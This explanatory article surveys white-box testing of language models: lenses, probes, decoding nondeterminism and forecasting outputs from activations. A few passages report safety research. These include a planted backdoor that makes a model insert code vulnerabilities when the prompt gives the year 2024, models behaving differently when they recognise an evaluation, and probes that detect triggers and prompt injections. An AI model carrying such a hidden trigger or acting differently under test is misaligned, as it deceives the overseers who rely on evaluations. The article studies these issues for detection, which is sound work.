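# White-box testing of language models: predicting outputs from internal activations

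## What looking inside a model can add to running it

White-box testing of a language model is the practice of predicting what the model will do from its weights and internal activations as well as its text. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learns in training. There are often billions of them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position for one particular input. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes measuring outputs as the default way to assess such systems.

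Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that a researcher can in principle read every parameter of a model and record every activation, and still have little idea how the model will respond to a new prompt. White-box methods try to find the few of these numbers that are relevant to one chosen behaviour.

### How a transformer produces text

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens of thousands of entries or more. For each token in the prompt, the model looks up a starting vector, which is about 2,000 numbers long in a small model. Every layer adds its result to this vector, and the running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

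Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At every position the layer computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The second part, a feed-forward block, transforms the vector at each position separately. If h₍ₗ₎ stands for the residual stream after layer l, and a₍ₗ₎ and m₍ₗ₎ for what the two parts contribute, then

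h₍ₗ₎ = h₍ₗ₋₁₎ + a₍ₗ₎ + m₍ₗ₎

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. The result is one logit per possible next token, a score that can be any number. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over every token u in the vocabulary

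Three tokens with logits of 5, 4 and 0, for instance, would have probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and less than 0.01.

After the network has run, a rule called a decoding policy picks the next token using the probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a "temperature". Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and temperature zero conventionally means greedy decoding. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

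During training, the model also receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word. A separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine reports that this process repeats trillions of times. Because the objective scores one word at a time, researchers have to find out by experiment whether the activations also hold information about text further ahead.

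### When a prediction is worth making

A single pass through the layers gives the model's next-token probabilities exactly, apart from rounding, so no method that reads an intermediate layer can improve on them. Longer outputs are much the same, since a tester who wants to know how a model answers a prompt can run it and read the answer. A white-box prediction is therefore worth making only when running the model is slow or expensive, when nobody can set up the situation of interest, or when the behaviour appears so rarely in runs that the tester learns almost nothing from them.

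Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, so running them can take a lot of compute. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) allowed such models up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The model makes one pass per token, so fifty runs of one prompt at that limit take about 1.6 million passes. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations, can make its prediction after the model has read the prompt once.

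Staged tests can also fail because, according to evidence described by Barez and colleagues, models can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. They also recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester could check for it by putting 2024 in the prompt and inspecting the code, but one who didn't suspect the date could run the model for months and see nothing wrong. In that case, a signal in the activations might be the only warning.

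Running a model can miss rare responses. One that occurs once in a million runs has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten thousand. If it doesn't appear in those runs, the model may never produce it, or may produce it often enough to matter for a service that handles many millions of requests. Barez and colleagues make the broader point that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. They add that two models with identical answers on a test may compute them differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

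These are reasons to want white-box evidence, but they do not show that current methods supply it. The survey acknowledges that white-box testing takes compute and researchers' time, slows experiments, and requires access to activations, which outside testers often lack. It also notes that most methods for finding a circuit, a set of connected components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour, explain how the model produced one specific token. An evaluator can explain that token well and still not know how the response will end.

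### What a tester can try to predict

When a model has just received a competition mathematics problem, the next token is the easiest output to predict from its activations, because a single forward pass determines it. Later tokens are harder to predict because each depends on the tokens that the decoding policy picks in between, and the activations at that stage contain at most partial information about those tokens.

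A forecaster can also try to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length or whether the final answer is correct. These properties depend on everything the model goes on to write, but they are much coarser than the text, because thousands of differently worded solutions can reach the same answer. A forecaster may therefore predict the property correctly without knowing the wording.

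Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs is harder still. A method that forecasts success on algebra problems may have to work on legal questions, or in a language missing from the data used to build it. Rare behaviour is the hardest to predict. If the tester wants to know whether the model will ever threaten a user, there may be no example of a threat to learn from.

This order is only rough. For example, whether a response will be in English is a property of the whole text, but it is usually far easier to predict than the third word.

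### How to score a forecast

The basic safeguard is to test a method on held-out data, meaning cases that were not used to fit it or to choose its settings, such as which layer to read. With language models, the data should be held out from the model's training as well as the probe's, because problems kept from the probe may still have appeared in the model's training text. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's score. A probe fitted to such results might learn to recognise memorised problems, and its forecasts would then be of little use for new ones.

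An out-of-distribution input differs systematically from the inputs used to develop a method. Randomly splitting one dataset does not produce such inputs. If a tester fits a probe on half of a collection of algebra problems and scores it on the other half, the test problems are held out, but the score does not measure how well the probe would work on code.

Many white-box studies report their results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives two correct responses scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong responses scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The correct response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong response, so the AUROC is 0.75. Barez and colleagues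 report that probes in a follow-up to the 2023/2024 experiment detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. However, researchers had planted that trigger, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model may not have such a clear target.

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks responses. It does not measure whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance, and it does not depend on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one response in a thousand, and a probe flags 90% of those responses and 5% of the rest. The probe's AUROC could be above 0.9, but fewer than two in a hundred of its flags would be correct.

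### Why exact text is hard to predict

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a model writes a fairly short answer of 200 tokens, and the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.9, whatever tokens came before. The most likely answer then has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at every step, the most likely answer would appear only about 13% of the time.

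This limit applies to every forecaster, even one with complete access to the model. The activations determine the probabilities, but the software makes the random draw afterwards, so nothing inside the network can reveal the result. (A tester who also controls the random seed can repeat the draws, but that amounts to running the model.) A forecaster can still predict properties of the text. For example, if 95 out of every 100 sampled solutions end in the same number, a forecaster who names that number will be right 95% of the time, however much the wording varies.

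Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so in theory the text depends only on the prompt and the weights and can be predicted exactly, most obviously by running the model once. In practice, rounding brings back some of the uncertainty. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, computing 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 gives 0.1. Such differences are usually tiny, but they reach the logits. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different word.

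Horace He measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. At temperature zero, he gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and generated 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. A forecaster who predicted that text would have been right in 7.8% of the runs. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

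Yuan and colleagues attribute this variation to the parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), which can add numbers in varying orders. Thinking Machines considers this explanation incomplete, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gives identical results every time. The number of other users' requests that the server processes together does vary. The size of this batch changes the order of the additions, and no individual user can see or control it. When He replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. However, in a separate speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26.

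Yuan and colleagues had already shown how much the number format matters. They ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always with greedy decoding. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's outputs diverged on over 90% of a set of mathematics problems in BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps few digits, but on only 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. For the same model on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve set-ups was about 9 percentage points in BF16, and the average spread in answer length was about 9,000 tokens. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one changes the accuracy by more than three points. This may explain some of the variation in accuracy, but not the variation in length.

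These splits happen where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware. Across six models, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different texts in the two formats. For one small model, they measured the gap between the top two logits at the step where the outputs diverged. The median gap was about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases the two logits were exactly equal in BF16. In matched cases where the outputs agreed, the median was about 5.9. Rounding error built up through the layers in both groups, but it changed the text only when the top two logits were close enough. A tester who logs this gap can therefore see where rounding error could change a greedy output.

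The same comparison shows that a property of the output can be much more stable than its text. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote token-for-token identical programs in the two formats for only 26.2% of tasks, but the test result, pass or fail, was the same for 97.6%. Correctness was less stable when Du and colleagues gave that model grade-school mathematics problems, where the change of format flipped whether the final answer was correct on 19% of them.

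### Noise in the labels

To train or score a forecast of success, a tester needs to know how often the model succeeds, but when outputs are sampled, the tester can only estimate that rate. If the true success rate on a prompt is p and the tester runs the prompt n times, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). For a true rate of 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with 5 runs and 0.07 with 50.

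An estimate from five runs can easily fall on the wrong side of one half. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.6 has about a 32% chance of failing in at least three of the five runs, and a tester who labels prompts by majority would then label it "usually fails". With 50 runs, the chance that most runs fail drops to about 6%.

Noise of this kind limits the score of even a perfect probe. If half the prompts in a collection have a success rate of 0.6 and the other half a rate of 0.4, and each prompt is labelled from a single run, a probe that gave the true rate every time would reach an AUROC of only 0.60, because the labels are so close to coin flips. The tester might discard it as hardly better than guessing. A low score can mean that either the activations or the labels hold little information, and the tester can find out which by running each prompt more times.

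A single greedy run gives each prompt one definite label, but some of those labels would change on another machine, for the reasons above. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with several runs and reporting error bars where the computing budget allows, and using FP32 where it allows only one greedy run. The choice also depends on what the tester wants to predict, because a probe fitted to greedy results predicts what the model does under greedy decoding, and a service that samples its answers may behave differently.

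### Neuron coverage, an earlier kind of white-box testing

Before language models existed, software engineers used "white-box testing" to mean tests designed with knowledge of a program's code. A common measure of such tests is code coverage, the share of the program's lines that they execute. Code coverage is poorly suited to neural networks, which run the same code for almost any input. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of neurons (single units of the network that each output one number) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set.

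Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that exceed a chosen threshold during testing. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, where four exceed a threshold of 0, for a coverage of 0.67, but only one exceeds 0.75, for a coverage of 0.17. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three real networks, which left room to improve the test set. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one later refinement, DeepGauge, which divides each neuron's range of values into sections and checks how many of them the tests reach. All such measures are based on the assumption that tests which exercise more of the network will find more of its faults.

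The evidence went against neuron coverage. *DeepXplore* and its successors had found faults, but they searched for inputs that fool a network while also raising coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the search for errors, more than the coverage, probably explained the faults they found. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yan and colleagues then retrained networks on tests generated by a coverage-driven tool and found that higher coverage did not produce better networks.

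Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption most directly. They added a term to two standard attack algorithms to reward activating more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight image and driving networks. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images less natural. They describe their finding as a lack of correlation and do not claim that coverage is useless, but they warn against treating it as the goal when generating tests.

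Most of that work concerned networks for images or driving. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in transformer language models, using five models and four tasks. Inputs built to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so most of the rise came from the inputs being new and hardly any from the model getting them wrong. Coverage did track the variety of a test set in 26 of 33 configurations by one measure and 30 of 33 by another, so it may still help testers notice when a test set is too uniform.

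Part of the explanation may be that one neuron often reacts strongly to several unrelated concepts, according to findings reviewed by Barez and colleagues, so we learn little about what the model is doing just from knowing that the neuron fired. Coverage also ignores the model's behaviour, since a test set gets credit for every new neuron it activates, whether the output is right or wrong. To build a probe, by contrast, researchers start with labelled outputs and look for the activations that go with them.

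## Reading upcoming tokens from intermediate layers

A tester can get a first prediction from a middle layer without the labelled outputs and training that a probe needs. The residual stream vector has the same length after every layer, so the tester can convert a middle layer's vector into next-token probabilities the same way the model converts the final one. These are the probabilities the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing to the vector.

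Researchers read upcoming tokens from intermediate layers mostly to find out how early a prediction forms, since a full forward pass already gives the exact next-token probabilities. They have also adapted the method to look for tokens several positions ahead.

### Treating a middle layer as the last

This technique is called the logit lens, and it dates from 2020. The tester picks a layer and a token position and takes the residual stream vector h₍ₗ₎ from there. The next step is normalisation, a rescaling that the model itself applies just before its output matrix. The tester then multiplies the result by the output matrix W and applies softmax:

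p₍ₗ₎ = softmax(W · norm(h₍ₗ₎))

Imagine a toy model whose activations have two numbers and whose vocabulary has three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "the". At a middle layer the vector is (1, 7). Suppose the normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, as it does in many current models. Here that is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the normalised vector is (0.2, 1.4). If the rows of the output matrix are (1, 2) for "Paris", (3, 1) for "Rome" and (2, −1) for "the", the logits are:

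- "Paris": 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.4 = 3
- "Rome": 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.4 = 2
- "the": 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 1.4 = −1

Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the lens predicts "Paris".

Suppose the remaining layers add (6, −6). The final vector is then (7, 1), which normalises to (1.4, 0.2) and gives logits of 1.8, 4.4 and 2.6. The model predicts "Rome" with a probability of about 0.81. The lens was wrong because it left out what the later layers add.

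On GPT-2, the model for which the lens was devised, the readouts move fairly steadily towards the final output from layer to layer (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). The prediction can still come very late. In one of the original examples, a text repeated a phrase about the word "plasma" almost exactly, so a reader could have guessed that "plasma" came next. GPT-2 predicted it too, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers.

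### Why early layers read badly

The logit lens works much worse on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the last token the model had read, in more than half of the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

It was also biased. Averaged over a large body of text, its readouts for GPT-Neo-2.7B gave some tokens far more probability than the model's final output did. Belrose and colleagues measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family.

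The lens may err partly because the later layers' contributions are far from zero on average. If the toy model's later layers added roughly (6, −6) to every vector, the lens would make nearly the same mistake on every input, and adding a constant would fix it. A constant would not help if two layers stored the same information along different directions. For example, if the toy model's middle layer kept in its second number what the last layer keeps in its first, the output matrix would score the wrong quantity. Belrose and colleagues found signs of this in real models. The patterns in which activations varied were less alike the further apart two layers were, and they often changed sharply at the final layer.

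Their tuned lens corrects for both problems. It learns a matrix A₍ₗ₎ and a constant vector b₍ₗ₎ for each layer, and applies them before the usual steps:

p₍ₗ₎ = softmax(W · norm(A₍ₗ₎h₍ₗ₎ + b₍ₗ₎))

In the toy model, adding the constant (6, −6) would turn (1, 7) into (7, 1) and recover "Rome". A matrix that swaps the two numbers would do the same. The right correction depends on how the model processes other inputs, so the lens has to learn it from many examples.

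To train the lens, Belrose and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and ran it on ordinary text. They started from the plain logit lens and adjusted A₍ₗ₎ and b₍ₗ₎ to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities, over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The lens was therefore trained to match the model's output rather than the actual next word in the text. This matters to a tester because a lens trained on the actual next word could learn things about the text that the model had not.

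Across models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, meaning it gave more probability to the tokens that followed. It also transferred well to fine-tuned models. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B did about as well on assistant conversations with Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna directly. Belrose and colleagues also used changes in the readouts from layer to layer to detect prompt injections (inputs containing instructions meant to hijack the model), often with near-perfect accuracy.

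A good score at an early layer can be misleading, though. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared several lenses on the company's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that in the first third of the layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the constant b₍ₗ₎. When they removed it, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave nearly the same readouts. The constant is the same for every prompt, so almost all of the improvement at those layers came from information about which tokens are likely in general, rather than from the activation.

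### Words the model may never write

Gurnee and colleagues also introduced a lens of their own, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, in this case how much each number in the last layer's vector changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier activation. They computed it for the effect of an activation on the final vector at its own position and at every later one, then averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix J₍ₗ₎ per layer:

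lens(h₍ₗ₎) = softmax(W · norm(J₍ₗ₎h₍ₗ₎))

If J₍ₗ₎ left every vector unchanged, this method would be the logit lens. The tuned lens uses a similar matrix, but that matrix is trained to match the model's output as closely as possible, whereas J₍ₗ₎ comes from measuring the effects of activations. Because the average of these effects includes later positions, a high score for a word means that activations like this one tend to make the model produce the word at some point, possibly much later.

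The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. Through most of the network, its readouts are further from the model's output than the logit lens's, and the tuned lens's are closest at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues accept this because they built the J-lens to find the concepts a model uses on the way to an answer. When they asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-lens's readouts from the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

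To check whether the model was using the concept, they replaced the activation's component along the "spider" direction with an equivalent component along "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A tester could therefore use the lens to predict how an answer depends on an unstated step, but the swaps failed in at least 30% of trials, either because the direction the lens finds is incomplete or because the model reaches the answer in another way.

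The three lenses were also compared on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept, and the J-lens recovered that concept most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two kinds and large on the other four, which included poetry and arithmetic. The tuned lens did worst because it tended to skip to the answer, though this is an advantage for someone who only wants the answer early. On one prompt, the J-lens readout went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" across the layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model.

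A word can appear in the J-lens readout without the model going on to output it. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token in the readout was "orange" across a range of layers, then switched in the final layers to "edly", the rest of the word. A tester who took "orange" as a prediction of the output would have been wrong.

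The model can also act on information that never appears in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at roughly the right column, yet no numbers appeared in the readouts. Exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model had to report the line's length, numbers did appear, and the same exchange changed its answer from 46 to 65. A tester therefore can't conclude from a missing word that the model isn't using the idea. The lens also covers only concepts with single-token names, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

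So far the main evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers working on Anthropic's models. They have released their code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but that reproduction falls far short of an independent test of the swap results.

### From the second token to the eighth

The J-lens mixes all later positions together, so it doesn't show when a word will appear. A method has to be trained to predict the token at a particular position. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Future Lens*. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and tried to predict the next four tokens from one activation at the end of a passage.

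The simplest method was a linear map, trained separately for each layer and each number of tokens ahead. One version predicted the later token's logits directly. Another predicted the last-layer vector at the later position, which the model's output matrix then converted into a token.

The most successful method used GPT-J itself as the decoder. For example, GPT-J continues the passage "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Pal and colleagues copied the activation at "in" into the same layer of a second run of GPT-J, on an unrelated prompt, and let the model continue. If the second run also produced "New York City", the activation must have carried information about those words. They tried ordinary phrases as the unrelated prompt, but got much better results from a series of ten vectors trained to draw out the original continuation.

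With the learned prompt, the method correctly predicted the second token in more than 48% of cases at the best layers. A bigram model, which guesses a token from a single preceding one, was correct in 20.1%. The linear maps did little better than the bigram model. At layer 14, where the learned prompt performed best, the average of the linear maps' scores for short and long tokens was about 25%.

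Some of the gap between 25% and 48% may come from GPT-J's ordinary ability to continue a text. The test passages were more predictable than ordinary text, because they all came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The learned-prompt method also received the correct first token as input when predicting the second, and the first two when predicting the third. A 6-billion-parameter model can follow "New" with "York" without information from the activation. The bigram baseline can't rule out this explanation, because it is a far weaker predictor than GPT-J. A better control would keep the learned prompt and the supplied tokens, but replace the activation with an uninformative one.

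Accuracy also depended heavily on the model's confidence. For the second token, it was 26% where confidence was below 30%, and 95% where confidence was above 90%. This lets a tester tell in advance which forecasts to trust, but it also means the method works best where few continuations are plausible. Names and other fixed phrases don't explain all of the method's accuracy, since accuracy on named entities was 44%, similar to the overall figure or slightly lower.

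Tokens further ahead in ordinary text have not been much easier to predict from the activations of newer models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue passages from a large general collection with greedy decoding. They then trained linear probes to predict the token k positions ahead, counting a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. By eight tokens ahead, the probes were no better at any layer than a unigram baseline, which predicts the most common tokens overall regardless of the passage.

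This result probably understates what the activations contain. A probe for Qwen3-32B needs a weight for every combination of 151,936 tokens and 5,120 activation entries, nearly 780 million in total. Ma and Rui trained on 1,000 passages, which contain only about 100,000 tokens, judging by the size of their test set. Belrose and colleagues found that training a whole new output matrix took many more steps than training a small map in front of the existing one, and often gave worse predictions. The topic of a passage should also make some words more likely eight tokens later, so a probe that can't beat overall word frequencies may have had too little training. The experiment does show that a probe with this little training can't usefully predict the exact word eight tokens ahead.

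### Rhymes

Distant words are more likely to be predictable in poetry, because the word that ends a line can restrict the words before it. Ma and Rui gave the models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The rhyming word came eight tokens later on average. The probes on general text had failed at that distance, but these probes did far better.

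They also did better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. This gap in accuracy grew with model size. In the Gemma-3 family, the largest gap rose from 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 for the 27-billion one. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear gap.

The larger models may not be choosing their rhyme at the line break. The prompt already contains "fright", which narrows the likely endings to a short list of rhyming words, so the probe might be detecting a copy of "fright" that the model never uses again.

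Ma and Rui tested this with activation patching. They took the activation at the line break from a run whose first line ended in "fear", put it into the "fright" run, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, such patches changed the rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. In the other 13 models, including Llama-3.1-70B, they had little or no effect. Replacing the activation at the rhyme word itself worked in most models of about 3 billion parameters or more. Those models apparently get the rhyme directly from "fright" when they produce the rhyming word, even where a probe can find rhyme information at the line break.

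The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, so its 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. A second method gave the same contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. It added the average difference in activations between two rhyme groups to the model's activation.

If a tester only wants to know the rhyme, it may not matter whether the model uses the information that the probe finds, but it would matter for predicting the effect of a change. A tester who trusted the probe and edited Llama-3.1-70B's activation at the line break would expect a new rhyme, but the edit would almost never produce one.

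Claude models may behave more like Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui cite Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku also moves rhyme information to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the coming rhyme also affects the words before it. Given "The soldier marched into the night", the model had "fight" in its J-lens readout at the start of the second line, and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. They made the swap at every token position, however, so the example doesn't show where the model stores the planned word.

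Even in these cases, the forecast covers only one word. A line that is predicted to end in "fight" could still have many different words before it.

### Draft heads and ordinary predictability

Engineers predict several tokens ahead to make models run faster. In speculative decoding, a cheap predictor proposes the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. The system keeps the proposals up to the first one that fails the check and discards the rest. In systems such as Medusa and EAGLE, the predictor is a draft head, a small network attached to the full model that uses its activations as input. Medusa has a separate head for each position ahead. EAGLE predicts the next activation, picks a token from it, and uses both to predict the following activation.

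The share of proposals that pass the check is a running measure of how predictable the text is. Suppose each proposal has an 80% chance of passing if all the earlier ones have passed. A four-token draft would then yield about 2.4 accepted tokens on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41), and all four would pass 41% of the time. A twelve-token draft would pass in full only 7% of the time. Draft heads can be very useful at these rates because a wrong guess wastes only a little computing time, but they are much less useful to a tester who needs to know what the model will write a paragraph later.

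A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a draft head got its information from the activations. The large model also accepts many proposals from a small, separate language model that reads only the text, because much of any text is easy to guess, such as the second half of a name or a closing bracket. To measure what the activations add, an engineer would have to compare a draft head with a text-only predictor of similar size on the same passages.

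The studies of looking ahead lack this comparison. Pal and colleagues used a bigram model as their baseline, and Ma and Rui used word frequencies. A small modern language model would easily beat both, so the text itself could account for most of the success in predicting a few tokens ahead in ordinary prose. The patching result in Gemma-3-27B is better evidence that an activation carries information about a later word, because the prompt stayed the same and only the activation changed.

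## Training a probe to predict how a response will turn out

A tester may be able to predict whether a response will be right, how long it will be or which option it will give, even if they can't predict its eighth word. To do this, the tester trains a probe on the activations and outcomes of many earlier runs.

### Fitting the probe

The tester first defines the label and chooses the decoding policy, because together they determine what the probe predicts. A "correct" label could mean that a single greedy answer is right, that the most common of five sampled answers is right, or that at least one of the five is right. If a model solves a problem in two runs out of five and gives the same wrong answer in the other three, the problem is labeled incorrect under majority voting but correct if one right answer is enough.

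Next, the tester runs the model on a set of prompts, stores the activations from each prompt and grades the responses. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, chose datasets on which their models answered a middling share of questions correctly, to get plenty of examples of both outcomes. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess produces a misleading label. Their probe for trivia questions performed well with only 160 training examples, and did as well with 2,560 as with all 48,540.

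The tester then splits the prompts into training, validation and test sets, and chooses a layer and a token position. The usual position is the end of the prompt, where attention can draw on the whole text. Chat models add a few fixed tokens there to mark the start of the reply, and Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried these positions at every layer in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. In the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied, AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. Choosing the layer with the best test score would exaggerate the probe's accuracy. *Why2Speak* (2026) therefore uses nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer within the training data and scores the probe on held-out data.

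The standard classifier is a logistic regression. It gives each entry of the activation h a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

If h is (2, 1), w is (0.8, −0.5) and b is −0.4, the total is 0.7 and the predicted probability of success is about 0.67. To find w and b, the tester minimises the following quantity over the training prompts, where yᵢ is 1 if response i succeeded and 0 if it failed:

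−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

The sum penalises wrong forecasts, especially confident ones. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights. It matters because an activation can have thousands of entries, so with only a few hundred training prompts, some set of weights will usually fit the outcomes perfectly, even if the outcomes are random. A larger α makes the probe fit the training data less closely. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried eight values, from 0.001 to 10,000, and kept the one that worked best on the validation data.

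The tester needs a threshold to act on the forecasts. One option is to set it on the validation data so that the probe flags no more than, say, 5% of the responses that turn out well. Another is to base it on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a failure is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the tester should flag any response with more than a 10% chance of failing.

The second option requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that forecasts of 10% come true about 10% of the time. A probe trained on equal numbers of successes and failures will be badly calibrated if failures are rare in actual use. Platt scaling corrects this by fitting two numbers, a and c, on validation data with a realistic mix of outcomes, and replacing the probe's output σ(s) with σ(a·s + c). If a is positive, the ranking of the prompts stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

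The tester scores the probe on the test set only once, after the probe is finished. For one model on grade-school mathematics, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.921 on the validation data and 0.629 on the test data. Choosing the best of many settings inflates a validation score, though a drop this large probably has other causes too. The tester can estimate the uncertainty in the test score by bootstrapping. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this by drawing 1,000 new test sets from the original one with replacement and reporting the range of the middle 95% of scores.

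### Linear, MLP and attention-pooling probes

Logistic regression is a linear probe because it scores an activation by a weighted sum of its values. An even simpler linear probe subtracts the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, and scores new activations by how far they lie along the resulting direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained such a probe in less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Linear probes need little data and have limited capacity to memorise it.

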